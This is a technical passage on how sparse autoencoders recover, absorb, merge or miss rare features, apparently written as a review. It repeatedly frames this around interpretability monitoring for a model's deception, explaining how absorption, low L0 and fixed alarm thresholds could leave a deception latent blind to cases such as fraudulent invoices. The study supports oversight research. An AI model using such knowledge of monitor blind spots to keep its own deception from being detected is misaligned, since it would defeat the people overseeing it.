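- No feature always accompanies another. Whenever feature i is present, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The strengths of the active features vary between 0 and 1, without gaps and without bunching at particular values.

The SAE has m latents, fewer than M, and uses at most K at a time. Its training need not be perfect, but its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest that such a dictionary could reach. Write pᵢ for the prevalence of feature i in the SAE's training data and T(m) for the total prevalence of all features beyond the m most common. The theorem is that the SAE recovers feature i whenever

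pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on K, the conditions above and how exact the recovery has to be, but not on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as wᵢ and fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature. In the four-feature example with three latents, only the lying feature is in the tail, so T(3) is 0.00001. The medicine feature, with a prevalence of 0.01, would pass if C were at most 1,000.

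The proof starts from a dictionary that holds the m most common features. Its error comes only from the features it lacks and is at most K·T(m), so the trained SAE's error is at most a constant times T(m). The SAE must therefore accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain a feature much more common than T(m), because reconstructing many of them badly would push its error above this limit.

Take a set of K features that the SAE reconstructs well, such as French, medicine and questions. Activations made from these three features fill a three-dimensional region. Peng and colleagues show that nearby activations must use similar latents, because small groups of latent directions never come close to cancelling. The SAE therefore cannot cover the region in patches that each use a different group of latents. In some patch of the region, the SAE uses a single group of three latents, which must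 span nearly the same three dimensions as the features.

The last step is to compare several such sets. French, medicine and questions correspond to one group of latents, and French, law and poetry to another. The two sets of features share only French, so the two groups share exactly one latent, which must be the latent for French. If no feature always accompanies another, there are enough different sets to isolate each feature this way. The researchers also verified their results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

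How many features this covers depends on how fast prevalence falls. Suppose the ith most common feature has a prevalence proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. The tail T(m) is then roughly proportional to m^(1−α). Ignoring constants, the rth feature passes when r^(−α) is at least m^(1−α), so the guarantee covers the first

r = m^(1−1/α)

features. The table works this out for 131,072 latents, the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained.

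| α | Features covered | Rarest one covered, relative to the most common | Latents needed to cover 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 1/11 | 10¹⁸ |
| 1.5 | 51 | 1/362 | 10⁹ |
| 2 | 362 | 1/131,072 | 10⁶ |

Under Zipf's law α is 1, and the guarantee disappears, because the many rare features together outweigh any single common one.

Even these figures understate the prevalence the theorem requires, because they leave out C. For K = 8, the constants in the proof give a C above 10¹⁹⁰. Since prevalence can't exceed 1, the theorem as proved covers no realistic dictionary, and only the exponent is informative.

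The bound is this loose partly because it has to hold for every dictionary with a low enough total error. That includes a dictionary that keeps thousands of rare features but omits one fairly common one, with the omission accounting for all of its permitted error. The theorem can rule this out only for features that are more common than the entire tail. Ordinary training doesn't favor such a dictionary, because replacing one of the rare features with the common one would lower the error.

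Peng and colleagues checked this with simulated data, in which each input combined 8 of 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents and measured how far down the list of features an SAE could go while still recovering at least 90 percent of them. For α = 1.6 and 2,048 latents, the formula gives 17 features. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the bound implies, and they tolerated some error in K. The paper's other experiments examine whether features persist as dictionaries grow, using two models that turn texts into vectors for search.

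The condition that no feature always accompanies another is a problem for monitoring. A feature for lying to the user is active only in conversations, so any feature for conversation always accompanies it. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for families of one broad feature and two narrow ones, but it requires each narrow feature to be active in at least a fixed share of the broad one's occurrences. The theorem's constant grows as that share shrinks. If conversations are a tenth of the text and lying occurs on one token in 100,000, the share is one in 10,000.

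### What reconstruction error reveals about rare features

Reconstruction error is much easier to measure than recovery, and it falls smoothly as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. With 128 active latents it comes to roughly

error = 2.14 · n^(−0.22) + 0.18

where n is the number of latents and the error is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. This gives 43 percent for 16,384 latents and 34 percent for 131,072. However wide the dictionary, the error would not fall below 18 percent. The constant term improved the fit substantially, and the researchers suggest that it may reflect noise or some other structure that an SAE cannot capture with a few latents.

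The falling part of the curve is consistent with SAEs learning features in order of frequency. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that if on-off features are equally strong and the prevalence of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−α), the error of the best dictionary of N latents falls as N^(−(α−1)). An error exponent of 0.22 would then correspond to an α of about 1.2, the least favorable row in the recovery table.

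This estimate of α is doubtful, though. The exponent in Gao and colleagues' formula rises from 0.16 with 32 active latents to 0.28 with 512, so it cannot depend only on how common the features are.

A smooth curve also doesn't show which features a dictionary has gained. In the four-feature example, the lying feature accounted for less than a thousandth of the total error, so a dictionary could gain or lose it without visibly changing the curve. Extra latents can also reduce the error by describing common features more finely. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, larger SAEs mostly have high reconstruction error on the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding width does not seem to resolve difficult kinds of text one at a time.

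Gao and colleagues do not treat low error as the goal. They also tested whether any single latent could predict the labels in each of 61 classification datasets, which cover properties such as sentiment or the language of a text. Wider dictionaries generally did better. This is more direct evidence that width helps recover features, but the researchers had to choose the features in advance, and most of those they chose are not rare.

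The same study found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error and that their error falls more slowly with width. A dictionary wide enough for a small model may therefore be too narrow for a frontier model.

### Curved features that use up latents

Some features take up several dimensions, although the discussion above treats each feature as one direction that a single latent can capture. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points in order around a circle. Researchers call such a curved shape a feature manifold. A dictionary can describe a circle with a few latents that together span its plane, or with many latents that each cover a short arc.

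Michaud and colleagues ask how an SAE would divide its latents between curved and ordinary features. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it has nᵢ latents, the best dictionary minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

An SAE needs only one latent for an on-off feature and gains nothing from a second, but adding latents for a curved feature may keep reducing the loss. When the researchers trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until they had added dozens of latents.

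Latents can go to slightly improving a very common feature instead of capturing rarer ones. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved, all the others were on-off, and the prevalence of the i-th most common feature was proportional to i^(−1.5). The best dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the curved one. The curved feature was about 5 billion times as common as the three-millionth, so an extra latent that improved it by one part in 5 billion reduced the loss as much as a latent that captured the rare feature completely.

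The number of features a dictionary covers depends on how quickly extra latents stop reducing the loss on a curved feature. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α − 1, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/α). With α at 1.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover about five times as many features.

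It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave like this. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, SAEs could use more than 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But every point on these surfaces had the same intensity. When Michaud and colleagues let the intensity vary, as it does in real models, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument against the danger.

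They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope. Thousands of latents on one curved feature would point in almost the same direction, but few latents in these dictionaries had such a close neighbor. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 such latents. In the one dictionary where they examined these pairs, the neighbor was always dead, so the pairs were not sharing a feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a milder form of the problem in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They identified curved representations of days, years, colors, temperatures and other quantities, and trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. On average, the SAEs used many more latents to represent each curve than the curve had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit and others to the decade. The widest dictionary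 was only twice as wide as the narrowest, so the experiment could not show whether curved features take a growing share of the latents as width increases.

Peng and colleagues take a more favorable view. They found that small sets of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colors, and argue that ordinary features that often occur together can produce such shapes.

A safety-relevant feature could be curved. One curve that Bhalla and colleagues found represents how uncertain scientific measurements are. If a model represents dishonesty along a similar curve, from tact to fraud, several latents may share it, and none would fire on every case of dishonesty.

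### Which frequency counts for deception?

Word frequency is a reasonable guide to feature frequency for chemical elements, but a poor one for deception. A search for "lie" returns text about people lying in bed and misses most lies, because liars seldom use the word.

In Peng and colleagues' theorem, the relevant quantity is the share of the SAE's training data on which the feature is active. The theorem takes the model's features as given, so it doesn't consider how often deception appeared in the model's own training data. In practice, that frequency may still affect how strongly the model represents deception, or whether it represents it at all.

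One way to count situations instead of words is to have a language model read the text. To measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for relevance to the concept. The same method could count lies that nobody labels as lies, but it needs a lot of text. The snippets contained about 20 million tokens, which was too few to provide enough examples of the Golden Gate Bridge. A concept at the cutoff for Anthropic's largest dictionary would be present on about two of those tokens.

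Lies in stories and news reports count towards the prevalence of the feature a model uses when it lies only if the model uses the same feature for other people's lies. If it does, the feature is as common as lying in general. If the model has a separate feature for its own lies, only text in which the model lies counts. Templeton and colleagues did not train on conversations in Claude's own format, so a feature specific to Claude misleading its user would have had a prevalence close to zero. The one-over-N rule would predict no latent for it at any feasible width.

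Adding conversations to the training text would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose conversations make up 1 percent of the text, the model lies in one conversation in 1,000, and the feature is active on 4 percent of the tokens in that conversation. The feature would then be active on one token in 2.5 million, and a dictionary would need about 2.5 million alive latents for an even chance of including it. If the model lies in only one conversation in 100,000, the dictionary would need 250 million, about 17 times as many as Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary has. Training only on conversations would bring that number back down to 2.5 million.

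## How do features get merged or hidden instead of dropped?

Besides keeping or dropping a feature, a dictionary can partly hide it or merge it with others.

Researchers use the word "absorption" for two opposite effects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption* for cases where a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026) use it in *HiPACE* for merging, where related features, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit.

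The difference between absorption and merging matters for a rare feature that occurs only within a common one, as lying to the user occurs only within conversation. Under absorption, the latent for lying still activates when the model lies, but the latent for conversation does not. Under merging, lying has no latent of its own and is at most weakly represented in the conversation latent. Absorption hides a dangerous feature only when that feature is the broader of the two. Deception, for example, is broader than financial fraud, so a deception latent may fail to activate on fraud.

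### Why sparsity hides the broad feature

Suppose a parent feature is active on 10 percent of tokens and its child is active on 2 percent, always together with the parent. An SAE can give each feature a separate latent, or it can let the child's latent write both directions and leave the parent's latent inactive on that 2 percent.

| Features present | Share of tokens | Active with separate latents | Active with full absorption |
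|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | none | none |
| Parent only | 8% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 2% | parent and child | child |
| Average active latents per token | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both arrangements reconstruct every token perfectly, so the sparser one wins. Its parent latent misses 2 of every 10 occurrences of the parent feature.

Training can reach full absorption in small steps. Let p and c be the directions of parent and child, orthogonal and of length one, and let δ run from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption):

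parent's encoder pattern = p − δc

child's decoder direction = c + δp

When both features are present, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp), which equals p + c for any δ. The two values sum to 2 − δ, so every small increase in δ lowers the L1 penalty and leaves the error at zero.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged part of that pair. One latent represented both features together, and the other fired only when the more general feature occurred alone. The SAE still represented the remaining two features correctly.

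Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent feature's strength vary slightly around 1, the parent latent still fired when the child was present, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. It stopped firing once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 in the child's presence. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could miss these weaker activations.

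### Words that begin with S

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers chose a feature with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters, trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations, and compared the probes with the latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries of size 16,000 and 65,000. Each letter had one or a few latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as its probe, but no dictionary classified the words as well as the probes did.

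One latent in layer 3 fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A different latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent's contribution reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other latent's did. When the researchers first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This latent was therefore supplying the spelling information, although a person who looked at its examples would label it "short".

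The researchers define the absorption rate as a share of the words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts if none of the main latents for its letter fire and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents together absorb the letter. The test also fails after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token.

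SAEBench's version of the absorption metric works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in every SAE design, though only slightly in nested SAEs (described in a later section). Raising L0 reduced absorption.

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, for example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with a lowercase l and another for words that begin with a capital L. A monitor can combine the two, because both have recognisable subjects and together they cover the letter. After absorption, the missing cases are in latents whose labels don't indicate that they include those cases.

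In a third pattern, composition, a latent represents a combination of features that can also occur separately. An SAE with latents for "red" and "triangle" may add one for "red triangle", because one active latent is sparser than two. The features don't have to form a hierarchy, since red things need not be triangles. A second SAE trained on the latents of a first split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

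*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found none whose concept lay wholly inside the parent's, so the picture of a child inside its parent is too simple for real dictionaries. In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main S latent fired on 77 percent of S tokens, and a latent for "st" fired on some of the rest. Each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1 percent of the tokens that the parent missed. Some misses were not caused by absorption, because no other latent fired in the parent's place.

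### A deception latent with gaps

Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for deception and another for invoice fraud. With full absorption, the fraud latent adds both directions to the reconstruction, and the deception latent doesn't activate on fraudulent invoices. Because the deception direction is still present, the problem wouldn't show up in the reconstruction error or the model's predictions. But a monitor that tracks only the deception latent would miss all of these invoices.

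The incentive for absorption is tiny when the features are rare. If one token in 100,000 involves deception and a fifth of those tokens involve fraud, absorption reduces the average number of active latents per token by 0.000002. In the idealized argument, however, nothing counteracts even this small incentive, and a training set of 4 billion tokens would contain 8,000 fraud tokens to learn from.

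A general deception latent is likely to miss the more common forms of deception, because a form that is common enough to get its own latent can be absorbed by it, so that the narrow latent fires instead of the general one. The general latent is likely to keep firing on forms too rare to get their own. Widening the dictionary makes a general deception latent more likely to exist, but it also adds narrow latents that can absorb some of its cases.

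Monitoring the narrower latents too would catch some of the missed cases. But if deception resembles spelling, there may be about a hundred such latents, each responsible for about 1 percent of the misses, and their descriptions might mention invoices or apologies but not deception. The absorption experiments used first letters because every word's first letter is known. To repeat them for deception, researchers would first need examples reliably labeled for deception.

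### Merging in a narrow dictionary

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens to a feature that has no latent. They found that the SAE reconstructs several features imperfectly instead of one perfectly, and they call this hedging. Their smallest experiment had two features and an SAE with a single latent. The more common feature was present on a quarter of the inputs.

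When the other feature, i, occurred independently of j, the latent represented only j, and the SAE's constant offset included i at a strength of 0.2, equal to i's probability. When i occurred only with j, in a fifth of j's occurrences, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of i as of j. When i was less likely to occur with j than without it, the latent contained a negative amount of i.

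A short calculation accounts for all three results. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when j is present. Squared error is smallest when the output equals the average activation in each case, so the offset should equal the average activation without j. The latent's direction should then equal the difference between the averages with and without j. If both features have strength 1, the amount of i in that difference is

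tilt towards i = P(i given j) − P(i given not j)

This is zero for independent features, 0.2 when i occurs only with j, and negative when j makes i less likely. The trained latent tilted by slightly more than 0.2 because it fires more strongly when both features are present, which gives those inputs more weight.

A stronger L1 penalty does not remove the tilt when i occurs only with j, because the tilt never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. If i also occurs without j, a tilted latent sometimes fires on those inputs, and a strong enough penalty can then prevent the merging.

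Widening a dictionary reduces hedging, which happens when there are too few latents, but increases absorption, because more specialized latents are available to take over cases from general ones.

To measure hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a copy of a trained SAE, then trained both the original and the extended copy on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, their directions should change as the new latents take over those parts. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. They found much more hedging in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536, the largest width tested.

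In one experiment, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to create these and other links. However, a latent added to such a small dictionary probably captures a fairly common feature, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens.

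### When does a rare feature share a latent?

Unfortunately, the tilt formula implies that a latent contains very little of a rare feature merged into it. If i occurs only with j, and in one of every thousand occurrences of j, then j's latent contains only a thousandth as much of i as of j. Even a thousand such features, all in orthogonal directions, would together tilt the latent by only about 3 percent.

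Lying to the user is even rarer, occurring on one conversation token in 10,000 under the earlier figures. Suppose conversation has strength 1 and lying has strength 5, as in the four-feature example. The conversation latent then contains 0.0005 of the lying direction, and it adds this trace to the reconstruction whether or not the model is lying. If the encoder tilts by the same amount, the latent fires only 0.25 percent more strongly during a lie. A monitor could not distinguish that increase from ordinary variation, so the dictionary has in practice dropped the feature.

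The SAE could instead replace j's latent with a joint latent that writes both features in full. Mencattini and colleagues worked out when this pays, for three orthogonal features and a dictionary of two latents that may both be active. Suppose the best dictionary with one feature per latent represents j and k and omits i. Replacing the latent for j with a joint latent for i and j lowers the error exactly when

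p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

Here p_ij is the probability that i and j are present and k is absent, and the other terms work the same way. The left side is the total probability that j occurs with i, and the right side is the total probability that j occurs without i, so the condition requires i to be present in more than half of j's occurrences. Lying would have to occur on most conversation tokens rather than on one in 10,000.

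A different merger could help a rare feature. If j and k share a joint latent, the other latent is free for i. This lowers the error when

p_i + p_ijk > p_j + p_k

If j and k almost always occur together, the right side is close to zero, and even a very rare i can get its own latent. The dictionary could also drop k, use one latent for i and j together, and use the other for j without i. This is the absorbing arrangement, and it pays only when

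p_ij > p_k + p_ik + p_jk

The combination of i and j must therefore occur more often than the feature it displaces, not counting cases where all three occur, but a rare i seldom occurs that often.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence drives merging, whereas Chanin and colleagues had proposed that correlation does. For example, two independent features each present on 60 percent of tokens satisfy the first inequality without being correlated. A child feature present in 20 percent of its parent's occurrences is correlated with the parent but does not satisfy the inequality. The disagreement arises largely because Mencattini and colleagues assume that a latent contains only whole features and has no offset, which excludes the slight tilts that Chanin and colleagues observed.

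A dangerous feature is most likely to merge with a neighbor of similar rarity. If manipulation were present on one token in 10,000 and 60 percent of those tokens also involved deception, a joint latent for the two would work better than one for manipulation alone. It would fire on lies and also on manipulation without deception, such as open emotional pressure. These numbers are invented, but a merger between related features that often occur together is a more plausible danger than a merger with a broad feature such as conversation.

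A penalty on active latents can also merge related features when several of them are present at once. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each of k active children consists of a shared family direction plus a part of its own of size α. Separate latents reconstruct all the children, and cost kλ if the penalty is λ per active latent. A single family latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The family latent is cheaper when

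λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α equal to 1, the penalty must exceed 2 to merge two active children and 1.25 to merge five. If only one child is active, no penalty is high enough, because either solution uses one latent. A form of deception that occurs without related forms therefore won't be merged this way if the dictionary is wide enough to have a latent for it.

### The price of keeping features separate

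Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, polysemanticity, to rate and distortion. For each latent, they find the true feature whose direction is closest, square the cosine of the angle between the two, and subtract the result from one. Polysemanticity is the average over all latents. It is 0 if every latent matches a single feature, and a latent midway between two orthogonal features scores 0.5. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is then

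R*(D₀, P₀) = the smallest L0 of any SAE with error at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀

Lowering P₀ cannot lower R*, because it only removes SAEs from the set of candidates. The same is true of any extra requirement, so this alone does not prove that cleaner latents require a tradeoff.

How much L0 a joint latent saves depends on how often its features occur together. Suppose two features always occur together, on a tenth of tokens. One joint latent reconstructs both with an L0 of 0.1, while separate latents need 0.2. If the features never occurred together, a joint latent would save nothing. More generally, suppose the most accurate SAE at some L0 mixes features and has lower error than any SAE with one feature per latent at that L0. The extra L0 that single-feature latents need to match that error then follows from the rule that error plus L0 equals the expected number of active features.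 The researchers therefore argue that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data, not just a better architecture or optimizer.

### What happens when L0 is wrong?

Merging can occur even in a dictionary with a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a model with five features, two of which were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When the researchers started a second SAE from the correct dictionary but trained it with an L0 of 1.8, its latents for the other four features all took on some of the feature correlated with them.

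Merging or hiding features can lower the average squared error. Suppose one feature occurs alone on 40 percent of tokens, both features occur together on another 40 percent, and only one latent may fire at a time. With one latent per feature, the error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent halfway towards the second feature reduces it to 0.2. Leaving the first latent alone and replacing the second with a latent for the combination removes the error entirely, and this is again the absorbing arrangement.

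In a larger model with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at once. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had 4.88. Researchers who choose the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features at this L0, and the mixing was worst in latents for common features. At an L0 of 18, which is too high, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

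The tilt formula suggests that a low L0 distorts rare latents much more than common ones. Suppose the limit on active latents keeps the conversation latent from firing alongside the lying latent. Every lie occurs in a conversation, but only about a tenth of other tokens do, so the lying latent should take on about 0.9 of the conversation direction. Its encoder might then respond to ordinary conversations and cause false alarms. The conversation latent takes on almost none of the lying direction.

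Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks. Small groups of latents classified best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their metrics.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the researchers saw signs that some latents in the Gemma dictionary became cleaner while others became more mixed. The starting L0 also matters. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started with a high L0 and moved down to the correct value learned the right features, but one that started too low never fully recovered.

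### Do trained SAEs reach the best dictionary?

The inequalities describe the dictionary with the lowest error, but training may not reach it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. On average, up to eight features were active at a time, and in some runs half of the features were children that occurred only with a parent. For a single parent and child, the best dictionary should in theory have one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined.

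None of 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. The same was true of another 3,300 SAEs trained the usual way, on small random batches. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, but the latent most similar to a typical feature had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and recovery required 0.95. Doubling the length of training made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 helped most, but it only raised the share of recovered features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

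A dictionary can reconstruct activations with low error while spreading each feature over many latents instead of merging it into one. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the latents correspond to features at all.

However, these SAEs were unusually dense. An average input activated between 75 and 123 latents, counting even minute activations, though 64 are enough to reconstruct any point in a 64-dimensional space. The SAEs also used the plain L1 penalty, which TopK and JumpReLU have largely replaced. In Peng and colleagues' much sparser simulations, TopK SAEs did recover many common features. Child features in Plascencia's experiment were also 32 times rarer than other features, so the effects of hierarchy and rarity cannot be separated.

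### Can a latent's label be trusted?

People rarely inspect latents one by one, because a dictionary may have millions. In the usual automated procedure, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A language model then gets the description and a mix of activating and random passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The share of correct predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

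Mencattini and colleagues audited this score and eight other SAEBench metrics on SAEs for Gemma. They reasoned that an SAE under tighter limits has to mix more features, so they compared pairs in which one SAE had a lower L0, a lower error or both, and neither was higher. The SAE with the tighter limits should score as less interpretable on a faithful metric, while an uninformative metric would rank half of the pairs wrongly.

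| Metric | Pairs in the wrong order, TopK | Pairs in the wrong order, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

Automated interpretability did worst of the nine on both kinds of SAE, although it takes by far the most compute. Only feature splitting beat chance on both. The researchers describe the audit as evidence of a mismatch, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

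One weakness of the audit is that it could count a metric's ranking of two SAEs as wrong when the ranking is right. The audit compares individual trained SAEs, but the theorem behind it concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible under given limits. An SAE with a higher L0 and a higher error than another may have trained badly, and the theorem allows its latents to be more mixed too.

The scoring procedure is a better reason for caution, because it mainly tests whether a description fits the passages on which the latent fires. In spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that latents in low-L0 SAEs tend to be right when they fire but miss many cases. Such latents may be easy to describe, which could explain why sparser dictionaries score well.

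The test is also unlikely to reveal the cases a latent misses when its concept is rare. If deception is present on one token in 100,000 and its latent misses a fifth of the cases, random text contains a missed case about once in 500,000 tokens. A latent could therefore get a perfect score for the label "deception" and still fail to activate on every fraudulent invoice. To find those misses, someone would need examples of fraud collected without using the latent.

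## Do the features in a small dictionary survive in a larger one?

Labeling the latents of a dictionary takes a lot of work, and researchers who later train a wider one would like to keep the labels. They can if the wider dictionary contains the old latents plus new ones. If training produces a different set of latents at each width, a deception latent from a dictionary of 16,000 latents may have no counterpart in one of a million. Information theorists have studied the similar question of when a sender can add detail to a coarse description without wasting bits.

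### Successive refinement

Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, consider a sender who describes a source in two stages. The first message uses R₁ bits per sample and gives the receiver an approximation X̂₁ with error D₁. An addendum of R₂ − R₁ bits then gives the receiver a better approximation X̂₂ with a smaller error D₂. The source is successively refinable if, for every choice of the two errors, both stages can reach the rate-distortion limit:

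R₁ = R(D₁) and R₂ = R(D₂)

The first message then gives the best description possible at its rate, and with the addendum, the description is as good as any single message could give at the combined rate.

A single Gaussian value fails this test if the sender encodes it alone. The best one-bit code has one boundary, at the mean. The best two-bit code keeps that boundary and adds one at 0.98 standard deviations on each side. The best three-bit code drops those two added boundaries and instead has boundaries at the mean and at 0.50, 1.05 and 1.75 standard deviations on each side. To choose the best code, the sender would therefore have to know in advance how many bits were available.

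Codes for long runs of samples avoid this problem for some sources. Equitz and Cover prove that nothing is lost exactly when the best approximations at the two error levels can form a Markov chain:

X → X̂₂ → X̂₁

This means that the coarse approximation adds no information about the original once the receiver has the fine one. To see why the condition is necessary, consider what the two approximations together reveal about X:

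I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂)

Reaching error D₂ takes R(D₂) bits for the first term alone, so if the total budget is R(D₂), the second term must be zero.

Long runs of Gaussian samples meet the condition. With a variance of 1, one bit per sample reduces the error to 1/4. The remaining error is again Gaussian, and one more bit reduces it to 1/16, which is the limit for two bits. The code is a tree, with coarse descriptions near the root and refinements on the branches. This makes encoding faster, because for a run of ten samples at two bits each, the sender compares the run with 2¹⁰ coarse descriptions and then 2¹⁰ refinements, instead of with 2²⁰ complete descriptions. Sources with a finite number of symbols, including on-off features, also meet the condition if distortion is the share of wrong symbols.

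Equitz and Cover's counterexample has three values, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose their probabilities are 45, 10 and 45 percent and that distortion is the absolute difference between the true value and the approximation. With no bits, the best guess is 2, because it is never off by more than one, so very coarse codes use 2 as one of their approximations. At some finer levels, the best code uses only 1 and 3, since the true value is rarely 2. The true value is somewhat more likely to be 2 when the coarse approximation is 2, but it is equally likely to be 2 whether the fine approximation is 1 or 3. The coarse description therefore contains information that the fine one lacks, and the bits used for that information are wasted when the coarse description is refined into the fine one.

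*All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) bounds the extra bits that coding in two stages requires. For squared error and independent samples, every source has a two-stage code that stays within half a bit per sample of the limit at both stages. If the first stage has to meet the limit exactly, the second needs at most one extra bit per sample. Half a bit is modest for a Gaussian source, where it halves the squared error, but large for a rare feature. In the four-feature example, reporting every occurrence of the lying feature takes 0.00018 bits per token, so the permitted loss is thousands of times larger.

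An SAE's code is a sum of a few dictionary entries. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, show that a sender can build such a code by describing the error, then the error of the error, and so on. The sender finds the entry that best matches the signal when scaled, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains, using the same dictionary. With M entries and a signal of n numbers, k steps leave a share of the squared length of about

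M^(−2k/n)

No dictionary of the same size can do better in the limit of large n, even if the sender chooses all k entries together. The sender can therefore stop after any number of entries and still have the lowest error possible with that many. But the proof requires a dictionary that grows exponentially with n. For each entry to halve the error on any signal of 768 numbers, the size of an activation in GPT-2 small, the dictionary would need about 2³⁸⁴ entries.

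### Where the analogy stops

If dictionaries behaved like refinable codes, a small dictionary would be a prefix of a larger one. A researcher who had labeled a dictionary of 16,000 latents would already have labels for the first 16,000 latents in a dictionary of a million. This happens in the simplest model, where features are orthogonal and equally strong and each latent represents one feature, because the best dictionary of any width then holds the most common features.

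But successive refinement relates bits to error and doesn't specify which entries a dictionary contains. Rotating every entry of a good code for independent Gaussian samples produces another code that is just as good and may share no entries with the original. Jeong and Kim note that their problem has no true representation and that a good dictionary should offer several alternatives with similar error. Their stages also add entries from one fixed dictionary, which is like raising L0. Widening an SAE changes the dictionary itself, and researchers usually train each width from scratch.

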